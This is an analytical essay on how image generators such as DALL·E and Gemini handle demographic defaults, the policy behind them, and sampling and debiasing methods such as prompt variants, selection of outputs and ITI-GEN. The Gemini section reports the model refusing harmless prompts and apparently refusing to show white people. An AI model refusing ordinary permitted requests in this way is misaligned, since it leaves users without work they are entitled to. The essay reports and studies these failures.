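In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI said in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that it wanted the images to "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It named a population but published no categories, shares or data source. The only result it reported was that users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change, which doesn't show how closely the images matched the world's population.

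OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level", but users soon suspected that the system was adding words to the end of their prompts. When Andy Baio, a Twitter user, entered the incomplete prompt "a sign that spells", he got images of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) also reported that OpenAI seemed to be changing prompts covertly. If this explanation is right, the system was already adding these words too broadly, since a prompt for a sign does not describe a person.

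In October 2023, OpenAI openly described how prompts were rewritten for DALL·E 3. ChatGPT expanded vague requests into detailed prompts and added attributes to people the user hadn't described. In the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a public account of the product's risks and tests, OpenAI wrote that it had "consciously chosen" to show more diverse groups when the prompt didn't specify their composition. The company no longer named a target population, and it conceded that the results might not match the make-up of any culture or region. In early versions, the rewriting also had side effects, such as adding people to scenes or giving human characteristics to non-human things.

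OpenAI tested whether the rewriting changed the prompts it was meant to change and used varied descriptions. The best configuration scored 77.1 on a scale that is only useful for comparing versions. OpenAI released one that scored 64.0 because it also weighed latency, performance and user experience.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Within three weeks, many users were angry about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about apparent refusals to show white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). Google paused image generation of people on 22 February and published an explanation the next day, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported.

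In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world and may want to see a range when they ask for football players or a person walking a dog. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, he wrote, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan denied that Google wanted it to refuse to create pictures of any group, but did not explain how the tuning worked or what proportions of people from different groups it aimed for.

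Target shares are relevant to the images of soldiers and Vikings but have little to do with the refusals. A rule about shares must specify which prompts it applies to, and Google's rule applied to too many. Different shares would not have solved this, since equal shares or today's population shares for the US or the world would also have put Black men in Nazi uniforms.

### A test for which prompts are open

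Raghavan's explanation gives two kinds of prompt that should not get the default range: those that ask for a specific type of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", and those with a particular cultural or historical context. Turning this into a usable test takes some care, because a prompt can settle one attribute and leave another open. The test therefore has to run separately for each attribute:

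1. If the prompt states the class, follow the prompt.
2. If it does not, imagine a set of pictures with the default shares. If that set would give a false account of the person, group or event in the prompt, use the actual make-up instead.
3. If the set would only contain some less usual examples, the attribute is open. Apply the default target, adjusted to any place or time in the prompt.

Distinguishing false images from unusual ones is difficult. A woman who operates on patients is a surgeon even where most surgeons are men, so the prompt "a surgeon" leaves gender open. The Founding Fathers were particular men, so a picture that shows some of them as Black women is false. If the test treated unusual images as false, employment statistics would determine the result for almost every prompt about a job, and the test would protect stereotypes.

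| Prompt | Gender | Race or skin tone | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white veterinarian with a dog | Open | Fixed (wording) | Open among adults |
| A German soldier in 1943 | Fixed (history) | Nearly fixed (history) | Open within military ages |
| A medieval English king | Fixed (wording) | Fixed (history) | Open, including children |
| A nurse in Lagos | Open | Open, but the place narrows it | Open among adults |

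Germany recruited a legion of Indian prisoners of war and several units of Central Asians, so a single picture of an Indian man in German uniform can be accurate. A set in which a quarter of the soldiers are Indian would still misrepresent the army as a whole, which is why the test applies to sets of images. Matching the historical shares would make such soldiers very rare without excluding them, and a user who wants one can ask. Women served the German forces as uniformed auxiliaries but not as soldiers, so all the soldiers should be men.

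Someone who prefers occupational shares could object that a set of CEOs with 50% women also misrepresents CEOs as a group. The reply has to depend on what the user wants from the prompt. A user who writes "a CEO" may want an invented example, while one who includes a date usually wants a record of that time. Adding a date, as in "a surgeon in 1950", is therefore usually enough to make historical shares the natural target.

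For the medieval king, the word "king" determines gender and the historical record determines race, but age can still vary. Henry VI became king before his first birthday. A system that switches off all variation for historical prompts would probably produce the same bearded man of fifty each time. Context can also allow an attribute to vary again. A picture of "a school play about a medieval English king" shows a pupil playing the king, who could be a Black girl.

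The scope test cannot correct a default target that ignores the place named in a prompt, such as "a nurse in Lagos". A white nurse could work there, so race is open under the test. But Lagos is overwhelmingly Black, and a target of equal shares over four racial groups would make only a quarter of the nurses Black. A target based on the world's population would also be far off. Using the population of Lagos solves this for race while leaving gender free to vary, which matters because many models produce only women for "nurse".

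Developers now run parts of such a test. In 2025, OpenAI checked whether its new image model changed attributes in prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which OpenAI expected no variation. The pictures matched expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. If a user states an attribute, OpenAI expects the model to follow it even if the picture is then historically inaccurate. Google's testers checked *Imagen 3*, the successor to the model behind the Gemini pictures, for mismatches with historically or culturally defined groups and found that it behaved as users would expect.

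These checks are useful, but they only catch unwanted variation. A generator that drew every doctor as a white man would still pass the founding-fathers test. Developers also need to test open prompts, as OpenAI did when it measured variation for prompts like "a doctor", and intermediate prompts like the nurse, where the output should be neither fully varied nor completely uniform.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily people notice them. One picture of a Black Nazi soldier is enough to embarrass a company, but a picture of a male surgeon looks normal, and people can only tell that women are missing by counting over many pictures. A developer who mainly wants to avoid bad publicity therefore has a reason to treat too many attributes as settled.

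### What developers say about unspecified people

In the 2025 addendum, its fullest recent statement on the subject, OpenAI wrote that the model should fill in missing details in a way that fits the context and shows "a relevant range of possibilities", without always choosing the most common demographics. OpenAI also wrote that its measurements do not imply a single correct balance of gender or race. Users can change the result through personal settings or by stating attributes in the prompt. OpenAI eventually aims to adapt pictures for underspecified prompts to the user's location.

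These statements are in some tension with how OpenAI planned to measure progress. For gender, it aimed to increase Shannon entropy, which amounts to aiming for 50/50.

Adapting the target to the user's location would help someone in Lagos who types "a nurse". It would be less helpful to a designer in Oslo preparing a leaflet for Nigerian hospitals. The same prompt would also produce different demographic shares in different countries, so an auditor working from one country would learn little about what users elsewhere receive.

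Google gave *Imagen 3* a different kind of aim, which was for pictures to reflect that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse". This rules out a share of zero for any group, but many distributions would still satisfy it. Google did say that its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the evaluations and then decides on a release.

OpenAI's more recent documents contain less on the subject. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) both cover harmful content, biological risk and ways of marking pictures as AI-made. Neither has a section on how the model depicts people whom the prompt doesn't describe. OpenAI may still have a rule for such cases, but users cannot find it in these documents or check the pictures against it.

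The omission fits a wider move towards user freedom. The Decoder reported in March 2025 that Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, argued that lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. This principle is sensible for deciding which requests to allow, but it doesn't settle whom to show when a request doesn't specify, because the model still has to show someone and its developers have shaped who that will be.

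A developer could ask the public about defaults. In August 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes the intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports broad agreement and some changes where people disagreed. OpenAI could use the same procedure to ask people in different countries about specific shares for the prompt "a doctor", though it would still choose the questions and decide which answers to adopt.

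### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump later used the Gemini pictures to argue for government action. His Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, covers what federal agencies may buy. The order doesn't name Gemini, but it refers to a major model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It also lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as an objectionable practice.

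Agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer requests for factual information accurately. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The order's other two examples, a refusal to make images celebrating white people's achievements and a model's answer about misgendering, have little to do with target shares. The pictures of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings were scope errors, because history determines the attribute in those prompts. The phrase about manipulating representation is much broader, and an official could apply it to a target of 50% women for "a doctor". The ban on judgments covers only intentional ones, so a developer who deliberately corrects a skewed default might be at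 risk, while one who leaves in place an accidental skew from a training-data filter would not.

A published target may be safer than a hidden one, because the order lets vendors be transparent about such judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. It is unclear how far the order applies to image generators. The Federal Register text covers only models that produce language, which includes a chatbot that rewrites prompts but not a separate image model.

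Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. Vought told agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply basic documents and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, bias test results and details of changes made by companies other than the developer. For image tools, agencies should use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

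Neither the order nor the guidance sets a target share for any group. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) cites a Stanford paper that calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". The difficulty is clear in pictures of people, because any set of generated doctors has some proportion of women.

Agencies have since applied the requirements differently. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter from May, passed them on to its purchasing staff. In October the Department of Defense issued standard contract language that gives contractors 15 business days to answer a notice about a possibly non-compliant output, as MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reported. A notice about one output suits cases like the Founding Fathers images, where a single picture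 can be wrong, but not disputes about shares across many outputs.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, softened its AI contract terms after public criticism. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and its partners had argued that undefined neutrality standards would let the government of the day decide which models comply. The new clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026, drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

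That phrase has no clear meaning for a picture either. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. If a prompt asks for a surgeon without specifying gender, one official could consider a picture of a woman ideological while another sees an ordinary surgeon.

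### Central defaults and user control

A central default makes one organisation answerable. Google could switch off the faulty feature for everyone at once, and a named executive had to explain the fault. A default also gives different users the same shares for the same prompt, and it works for people who never think about shares. But a mistake also reaches every user. Accountability also depends on the organisation publishing its rule, and users of DALL·E 2 had to infer the rule from words on signs in the generated images.

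User control handles disagreement about the target better than developer control does. People who want current workforce shares and people who want equal ones could each get what they want without accepting a developer's view of fairness. But users usually control the output through the prompt, which works on one picture at a time. Writing "a woman doctor" fixes the doctor's gender in that picture but doesn't set the share of women across pictures.

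Vague instructions do not set a target either. Mind the Product also tested ChatGPT with 11 job titles in April 2026, making two pictures for each job, one with a plain prompt and one with an added instruction to avoid stereotypes. Of the 11 people in the plain-prompt pictures, seven were men and nine were white. With the instruction, almost every picture showed a woman, and nine of the 11 people had racially ambiguous features. Twenty-two pictures are too few to estimate shares for any job, but the similarity across jobs suggests that the instruction replaced one default with another. A user who wants a mixture needs a setting that accepts shares, or has to plan the set and request each kind of picture separately.

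Such a setting could be misused. Someone could ask for 1,000 pictures of thieves and set the share with dark skin to 100%. Users can already request these pictures one by one, but then each prompt states the skin color and a filter can detect it. OpenAI's current safeguards check each request and each finished picture against its policies. A single picture of a dark-skinned thief might pass all of these checks, because the problem is the proportion across the set. To catch this, the system would have to check the declared target or count skin tones across the whole set.

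The best arrangement is probably for the developer to publish a default target and a scope test, and to let a company building on the model replace them with a declared target for its own use. That company knows what the pictures are for and sees enough of them to notice a pattern. A user's explicit wording would override either target for a particular picture, within the developer's content rules. Companies that declare nothing would still pass on the developer's default, as the hiring-post tool nearly did.

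## Prompt variants and selection of finished outputs

A company that builds on a hosted model can usually send prompts and receive outputs but cannot change the model. It can therefore work toward its declared target only by rewording the prompt or choosing among the finished outputs.

### Writing the class into the prompt

The simplest method draws a class from the target distribution q for each picture and adds it to the prompt. For a target of 50% women, a program picks "man" or "woman" with equal probability and asks for a doctor of that gender. If the model always complies, the shares match q with only one query per picture, and the user doesn't need to know the source distribution p.

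Nizam and Davis built a system around this idea. The user chooses equal shares, statistics for a place such as the US, or their own figures. For statistics, the language model GPT-4o returns a list of groups with their shares, its sources and a confidence score. One example for "a doctor" gives 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. The system then writes one prompt variant per group. Instead of drawing groups at random, it gives group i a quota of about q_i · N pictures, where q_i is the group's target share and N is the total number of pictures. It saves the target and its sources so that others can check them.

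Some prompts, such as "a smiling person", have no matching statistics. For these, GPT-4o has to report a confidence of zero, and the system uses equal shares of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical scale that runs from very light (I) to very dark (VI). Nizam and Davis acknowledge that GPT-4o's figures may be wrong even when its confidence is high enough for the system to use them.

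Nizam and Davis tested the system on 30 occupations with Realistic Vision 5.1, a version of Stable Diffusion. For each occupation, they made 50 pictures with the plain prompt and 50 with equal shares as the target. In high-prestige jobs such as judge and surgeon, the two darkest skin types rose from under 2% of pictures to 30%. They also computed the sum of squared differences from equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, which would be 0.667 if every picture fell into the same class. The average over all jobs fell from 0.129 to 0.030. The sum also fell for three other models, including DALL·E 2 (from 0.029 to 0.007). Because the prompts named racial groups rather than skin tones, the sum might not have been zero even if every picture had matched its prompt.

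A general request for diversity did much worse. EntiGen, a method that adds such a request to the prompt, scored 0.378 on the same occupations, well above the unmodified model's 0.129. Between 77% and 93% of its pictures showed dark skin, depending on the prestige of the job. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions in the training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so words for dark skin have a strong effect while words for light skin have little. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, it also limits their own method, because asking for light skin would do little in low-prestige jobs, where the model shows dark skin by default. Their remaining error was in fact largest in those jobs. Dividing the budget fixes only the number of prompts of each kind and does not guarantee the target regardless of the model's tendencies, although Nizam and Davis write that it does.

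Naming a class can also change how its members look. In a stress test with a target of 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian, 43 of 50 pictures fell into the darkest skin type and none into the two types next to it. Black people have a much wider range of skin tones than that. Nizam and Davis did not check whether the added words also changed clothing, setting or facial expression.

### Counting past choices

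In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted to help a news editor who illustrates stories with a commercial generator. They had ChatGPT write 200 headlines about career success that mentioned no names, genders or races, and asked DALL·E 3 to illustrate them. All but three of the pictures showed men, and about 90% of the people were White.

DebiasPI starts with a target number of pictures for each class, for example 25 men and 25 women. It sends DALL·E 3 a headline with the list of classes and lets the model pick one. After each picture, it reduces the count for that class by one. When a count reaches zero, it tells the model to stop using that class. To identify a picture's class, it can either ask the model what it drew or use an outside classifier. Asking the model is simpler, but it doesn't detect when a picture differs from the model's report.

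The counting accounted for most of the improvement. Listing "male" and "female" as options without specifying shares gave 71% men, and asking for 50% of each gave 56% men. With counting, a request for 90% women in 50 pictures produced exactly 45 women and 5 men, and a request for equal shares of nine racial groups produced five or six pictures of each.

A request for 90% White people produced 40 out of 50, or 80%, although the paper describes the result as exact. Rounding is the probable cause, since 90% would have left only five pictures for eight other groups, and each of those groups received one or two. Skin tone was harder to control. Even with a target weighted heavily towards light skin, DALL·E 3 produced none of the four palest shades on a ten-shade scale, and counting cannot help with a class that the model never produces.

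Counting also affects the order of the pictures. The model produces its most common classes first, until their allotted numbers are used up, so the classes it rarely produces are concentrated at the end. An editor who stops halfway therefore gets the wrong share of each class. If the headlines are sorted by topic, the last topics also get most of the people from the rarely produced groups. Bonna and colleagues suggest splitting a long run into smaller ones with the same target, which reduces both problems. Shuffling the classes before the first picture would remove both, provided the model produced the requested class each time.

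### Why the model should not make the random choice

Asking for "50% of each" leaves the random choice to the model, and language models are bad at choosing randomly. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions, including a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. When each draw was a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical test for every distribution. The median model passed for only one of the 15 distributions even when it produced all 1,000 draws in a single response, where it could take its earlier draws into account.

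The same weakness appears when a language model writes prompts for an image generator. Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 prompts each, one per request, for a picture of a person in a coat. The instructions gave target shares from the US census for gender and race, and equal shares for seven coat colours.

| | Target | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49.5% | 75.0% | 31.7% | 2.8% |
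| Hispanic people | 20.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 42.9% |
| Green coats | 14.3% | 54% | 96% | 55% |

An image model that followed these prompts perfectly would reproduce the same errors.

In principle, a language model could sample correctly. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a program then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. For a 70/30 target, the model would need to give one answer a probability of 70% and the other 30%. The natural logarithms of those two probabilities differ by 0.85. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured a difference of 6.5 when the prompt did not state the distribution and 14.75 when it did. Stating the distribution therefore made the answer less random, with odds of about 2.5 million to one. Raising the temperature, a setting, evens out the probabilities, but it would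 have to be about 17 to reduce the difference from 14.75 to 0.85, and the maximum that users could set was 2.

A likely reason is that the model has learned to give the best answer, and the best single guess for a 70/30 draw is always the 70% class. This would be another case where training on individual outputs destroys a mixture. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of randomness in language models, cites a finding consistent with this, that models produce better random numbers before the training that turns them into assistants than after it.

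Language models sample more reliably when the randomness comes from outside the model. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found them much more reliable at converting a draw from one distribution into a draw from another than at sampling directly. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reduced bias in simulated coin flips by giving the model an externally generated random result to accept or reject. Without outside randomness, a Llama 3.1 model that had to produce a 1 with 75% probability wrote that it would make "a fair and transparent decision", then simply chose a number from the range that stood for 1.

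*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes outside tools as the dominant solution and offers an alternative for users who have only a chat window. The model writes two random-looking strings, and the draw depends on how their characters compare. Models favour certain characters, so a single string gives skewed draws, but comparing two strings partly cancels this preference. Users who can run code can more easily draw the class with one line before sending the prompt.

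Jiang and colleagues compared the two approaches on an image model. They told HiDream-O1-Image to choose uniformly among 16 combinations of gender, age and race for each headshot. Only five combinations appeared in 1,000 pictures, all of them women and none White. When an outside program drew the combination and wrote it into the prompt, all 16 appeared.

### Requested and realised classes

An outside draw fixes only which class the prompt requests. Suppose a program asks for men and women equally often. Requests for a man succeed 95% of the time, requests for a woman succeed 70% of the time, and every failure produces the other gender. The share of men is then

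0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 62.5%

and the share of women is 37.5%. Someone who checked only the prompts would report a perfect 50/50 split.

If the success rates are known, the program can compensate by asking for women more often. Requesting women 69.2% of the time brings the realised shares to 50/50. But even a program that asked only for women would get 30% men, so a target of 80% women can't be met. The success rates may also change with the occupation in the prompt or with the next version of the model.

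Success rates vary enormously between tasks. Jiang and colleagues counted how often an output belonged to the class that its prompt had requested:

| Task | Model | Requests that produced the requested class |
|---|---|---|
| Headshot, 16 combinations of gender, age and race | HiDream | 97.4% |
| Group photo of three people, 8 demographic mixes | HiDream | 21.9% |
| Invented patient, 4 levels of social vulnerability in the home area | GPT-5.5 | 35.6% |

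GPT-5.5 labelled the pictures. For the patients, the prompt asked for a US postcode in a given quarter of a national vulnerability index, and Jiang and colleagues looked up each generated postcode in that index. Of the failures, 99.5% were in areas more vulnerable than the prompt requested, so the errors did not cancel out.

Failures can also concentrate in one class. When the image model Flux was asked for a Hispanic or Latino person, GPT-5.5 labelled 46.9% of the results as Asian. With equal requests for four racial groups, this moves about 12% of the whole set from Hispanic or Latino to Asian. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, since Hispanic people do not share a single appearance and GPT-5.5 had to choose one of four groups.

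### Selecting finished outputs

Selection avoids the problem of failed requests because it classifies each output after the model has made it. The user generates more outputs than needed and returns a subset with the right classes. Jiang and colleagues' basic algorithm is the random demand coupon collector, named after the puzzle of how many packets someone has to buy to complete a set of coupons. To return m outputs, it proceeds as follows:

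1. Draw a list of m classes from the target distribution. For four doctors and a 50/50 target, the list might be woman, man, woman, woman.
2. Send the same prompt repeatedly, classify every output and keep them all.
3. Stop as soon as the kept outputs contain enough of each class to fill the list, which here means three women and one man.
4. Fill each place on the list with a randomly chosen output of the right class, using no output twice.

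The program draws the list before it examines any outputs, so the model's bias toward some classes cannot influence which classes the user receives. That bias affects only how long the search takes.

Jiang and colleagues call the result "universally exact", meaning that the procedure returns every possible list of classes with exactly the probability the target gives it. This holds for any source distribution p, as long as the model sometimes produces every class in the target, so the user doesn't have to estimate p. The probabilities hold over many runs, so a single batch of four can still contain four women. The guarantee is for the classes the classifier assigns, so labeling errors carry over into the result.

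No exact method is guaranteed to finish within a fixed number of queries. If 5% of a model's doctors are women, there is a 7.7% chance that 50 pictures include none. A program limited to those 50 pictures could not fill a list containing a woman. Jiang and colleagues prove that any method with a fixed query limit misses the target for almost every p.

### What selection costs

For a single output, the average number of queries is

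q_1/p_1 + q_2/p_2 + … + q_k/p_k

because a class with probability p_i takes 1/p_i queries to appear on average, and the program waits for that class in a share q_i of runs. No exact method that works without knowing p can do better. In large batches, the scarcest class relative to its target determines the cost, which approaches the largest of the ratios q_i/p_i per returned output.

Suppose that women make up 5% of the doctors a model generates and should make up half. The ratio of the target share to the model's share is 0.50/0.05 = 10, so the program needs about ten queries for each picture it returns. To return 1,000 doctors, it needs about 500 women, which takes roughly 10,000 pictures. Those pictures also include about 9,500 men, more than enough to fill the other 500 places.

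| Women in the model's outputs | Queries for one picture, target 50% | Queries per picture in a large batch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5 | 10 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 5 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, the model already meets the target, so the first picture would do. But the program doesn't know p, so it draws "man" or "woman" in advance and then queries the model until a picture matches. With 16 equally likely classes, a single picture would take 16 queries on average. Large batches need fewer extra queries per picture, because surplus pictures can fill other places on the list.

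A user who knew p could avoid the waste by accepting each output with a probability proportional to q_i/p_i for its class. But estimating p well enough for this takes many queries. In a simulation with eight classes and 100 returned outputs, Jiang and colleagues' most precise version of this approach used 242 queries per output, most of them to estimate p. The largest q_i/p_i in that simulation is 4.7, so a user who already knew p would need only about 4.7 queries per output on average.

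### Accepting a small error

Most users can tolerate a small deviation from the target, so Jiang and colleagues also give a version that stops early. After each query, it computes the probability α that the outputs so far could fill a list drawn from the target. If the program stops, it returns a list drawn only from those it can fill. The total variation distance between the distribution of these lists and the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is 1 − α. The program stops when this distance falls below a tolerance set by the user, or earlier if it can already fill its original list.

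With four pictures and a 50/50 target, as before, there are 16 equally likely lists. Once the program has at least four men and one woman, it can fill the five lists that contain at most one woman, so α is 5/16. A second woman raises α to 11/16, and a third raises it to 15/16. With a tolerance of one third, the program can stop at the second woman, because the distance is then 5/16, or about 0.31. If women make up 5% of the model's outputs, stopping there reduces the average number of queries for the four pictures from about 40 to about 33. The reduction comes entirely from lists with three or four women, so the returned pictures show somewhat fewer women than the target.

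Averaged over many runs, the distance from the target cannot exceed the tolerance, whatever p is. The user can instead cap the number of queries and accept the remaining error, which suits a fixed budget better.

The savings are larger when p is moderately uneven. In the eight-class simulation, the rarest class made up 3% of the source and 14% of the target. Returning the first outputs without selection gave a KL divergence (another measure of distance between distributions) of 0.19 per output. The early-stopping versions brought the divergence below 0.05 with about two queries per output, less than half the number an exact match would need in a large batch.

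### Using prompts and selection together

Selection takes many queries when the model rarely produces a class, and it fails when the model never produces it, as with most of the 16 combinations under HiDream's plain headshot prompt. Prompt variants can supply the missing classes, and selection can then correct for the requests that failed. In the earlier example, equal requests for men and women gave 37.5% women. Selecting an even split from those pictures takes about 1.3 queries per returned picture (0.50/0.375), compared with ten if the plain prompt gives only 5% women.

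Jiang and colleagues tested prompt variants together with selection on sets of 50 headshots, aiming for equal shares of the 16 combinations. They made 1,000 pictures per model and simulated repeated runs by drawing from that pool. With a limit of 500 queries, the KL divergence fell below 0.00015 for all three image models. HiDream and Qwen-Image needed about 3.1 queries per returned picture, and Flux, which had more trouble with requests for Hispanic people, needed 5.1. If a model complies with every request, selection uses extra queries without improving the shares, and the user can keep the first 50 pictures. HiDream is close to that point, with a compliance rate of 97.4%.

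The group photos benefited more. Of HiDream's pictures, 21.9% matched their own request, but 62.4% matched one of the eight mixes in the target. If a request for one woman and two men produces a picture of two women and one man, that picture can still count toward another mix. With a limit of 1,000 queries for 50 photos, selection came very close to equal shares of the eight mixes at about 12 queries per photo. Qwen-Image produced one particular mix only once in 1,000 pictures. At that rate, matching the target exactly in a large batch would take about 125 queries per photo, although an estimate based on a single picture is unreliable.

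Adding prompt variants can reduce variety within each class, because selection then keeps whatever variety the variants produce instead of the model's usual variety under a plain prompt. In Nizam and Davis's stress test, the variants produced a narrow range of skin tones.

A prompt can also help without naming the attribute. For the invented patients, Jiang and colleagues also had a program draw a US county at random and ask GPT-5.5 for a patient living in or near it, without mentioning social vulnerability. Exactly matching equal shares of the four vulnerability levels then took 1.7 queries per patient, compared with 21.4 when the prompt named the level. The selected patients also came from more places. The five most common cities accounted for 15% of them, compared with 42% when the prompt named the level, although both sets met the same vulnerability target.

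## Attribute tokens learned from reference images

Writing the class into the prompt works only when the class has a name that the model renders correctly. Everyday language has no agreed words for the six Fitzpatrick skin types. Even eyeglasses are hard to control with words, because image models handle "without" badly and often produce glasses when prompted for none. In *ITI-GEN*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion for equal numbers of headshots with and without eyeglasses, and the discrepancy they measured corresponds to a split of about 88 to 12.

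ITI-GEN specifies each class with reference photos instead of words. It uses a few dozen labelled photos per class to learn a short addition to the prompt that makes the model generate that class. Zhang and colleagues call these additions inclusive tokens.

### How ITI-GEN learns the tokens

A text-to-image model receives a prompt as a sequence of vectors called tokens, roughly one per word. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Zhang and colleagues used, each token consists of 768 numbers. A token doesn't have to correspond to a real word. For each class, ITI-GEN adds three new tokens after the prompt, sets their numbers to zero and adjusts them during training, leaving the image model unchanged.

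Training uses CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a fitting caption get similar embeddings. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so tokens learned in CLIP also work in Stable Diffusion. Training therefore doesn't require generating pictures, and learning one attribute takes about five minutes on a single graphics card.

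The obvious approach would be to make each prompt's embedding as similar as possible to the embeddings of its reference photos. Zhang and colleagues found that this makes the prompt take in the whole content of the photos instead of the attribute, and that the generated pictures often look much worse. ITI-GEN compares differences instead. For two classes a and b, the direction alignment loss is

L_dir = 1 − cos(I_a − I_b, P_a − P_b)

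Here I_a and I_b are the average embeddings of the reference photos in each class, and P_a and P_b are the embeddings of the prompts with each class's tokens. The loss is zero when the difference between the prompt embeddings points in the same direction as the difference between the average photo embeddings, because their cosine is then 1. With more than two classes, training sums the loss over every pair.

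Subtraction removes what the two groups of photos share. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for studio lighting and one for glasses. If the averages are (0.9, 0.5) for photos with glasses and (0.9, 0.1) for photos without, the difference is (0, 0.4), and the lighting cancels out. But if most of the people with glasses were men and most of the others were women, a third number for gender would not cancel, and the tokens would pick up gender along with glasses.

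The direction loss constrains only the gap between two prompts, so both can drift away from "a headshot of a person" together. A second term, the semantic consistency loss, limits this drift:

L_sem = max(0, 0.8 − cos(P, T))

P is the embedding of a prompt with learned tokens, and T is the embedding of the original prompt. The term is zero when their similarity is at least 0.8, the average similarity Zhang and colleagues measured between the original prompt and handwritten prompts for 40 attributes. They measured the term's effect using FID, a distance between generated pictures and real photos for which lower is better. With reference photos from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, FID was 60.4 with the term and 77.8 without it. The unmodified model scored 67.4, so tokens trained without the term gave a worse FID than no tokens.

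### From tokens to shares

ITI-GEN sets each class's share the same way written prompt variants do. A program draws each picture's class from the target distribution and adds that class's tokens to the prompt, although the model may still produce another class. Zhang and colleagues tested only equal shares, but changing the target requires no new training.

The reference photos don't have to be balanced, because the draw determines each group's share of the output. Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio of men to women among the photos and still got a nearly even split in the output. Blurred photos also worked, as did a set showing little variety of people.

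To combine several attributes, ITI-GEN adds their token sets element by element, so the tokens for "woman" and "dark skin" become three tokens instead of six. Concatenating the sets sometimes lowered image quality or lost an attribute. Each reference set needs labels for only one attribute, so the gender photos can come from CelebA and the skin tone examples from a set of computer-generated faces.

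Six binary attributes need only 12 token sets (36 vectors), but these combine into 2⁶ = 64 prompts. Training has to process all 64 because, with several attributes, P_a is an average over every prompt that contains class a, here 32 prompts per class.

### The original results

Zhang and colleagues tested 40 binary attributes from CelebA with five prompts, such as "a headshot of a doctor", and made 200 pictures per prompt for each attribute. They measured the KL divergence from equal shares. The divergence is 0 for an even split, 0.08 for 70/30, 0.37 for 90/10 and 0.69 when every picture falls into the same class. The table gives averages over the five prompts.

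| Attribute | Unmodified model | Class named in the prompt | ITI-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.343 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Young or old | 0.578 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Pale skin | 0.308 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.375 | 0.371 | 0.000 |
| Mustache | 0.111 | 0.241 | 0.000 |
| Smiling | 0.134 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Naming the class already works almost perfectly for gender, so learned tokens add nothing there. They help most when one class is the absence of a feature. In a fuller comparison using a single prompt, ITI-GEN came closer to equal shares than written class names did for 35 of the 40 attributes. It did much worse for necklaces (0.495, compared with 0.059 for written class names).

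The method also works for attributes with more classes, including nine age groups and six skin tones, and for pictures without people. Tokens for levels of colourfulness, learned from landscape photos with the prompt "a photo of a natural scene", also changed the colours of images generated from the prompt "a castle on the cliff".

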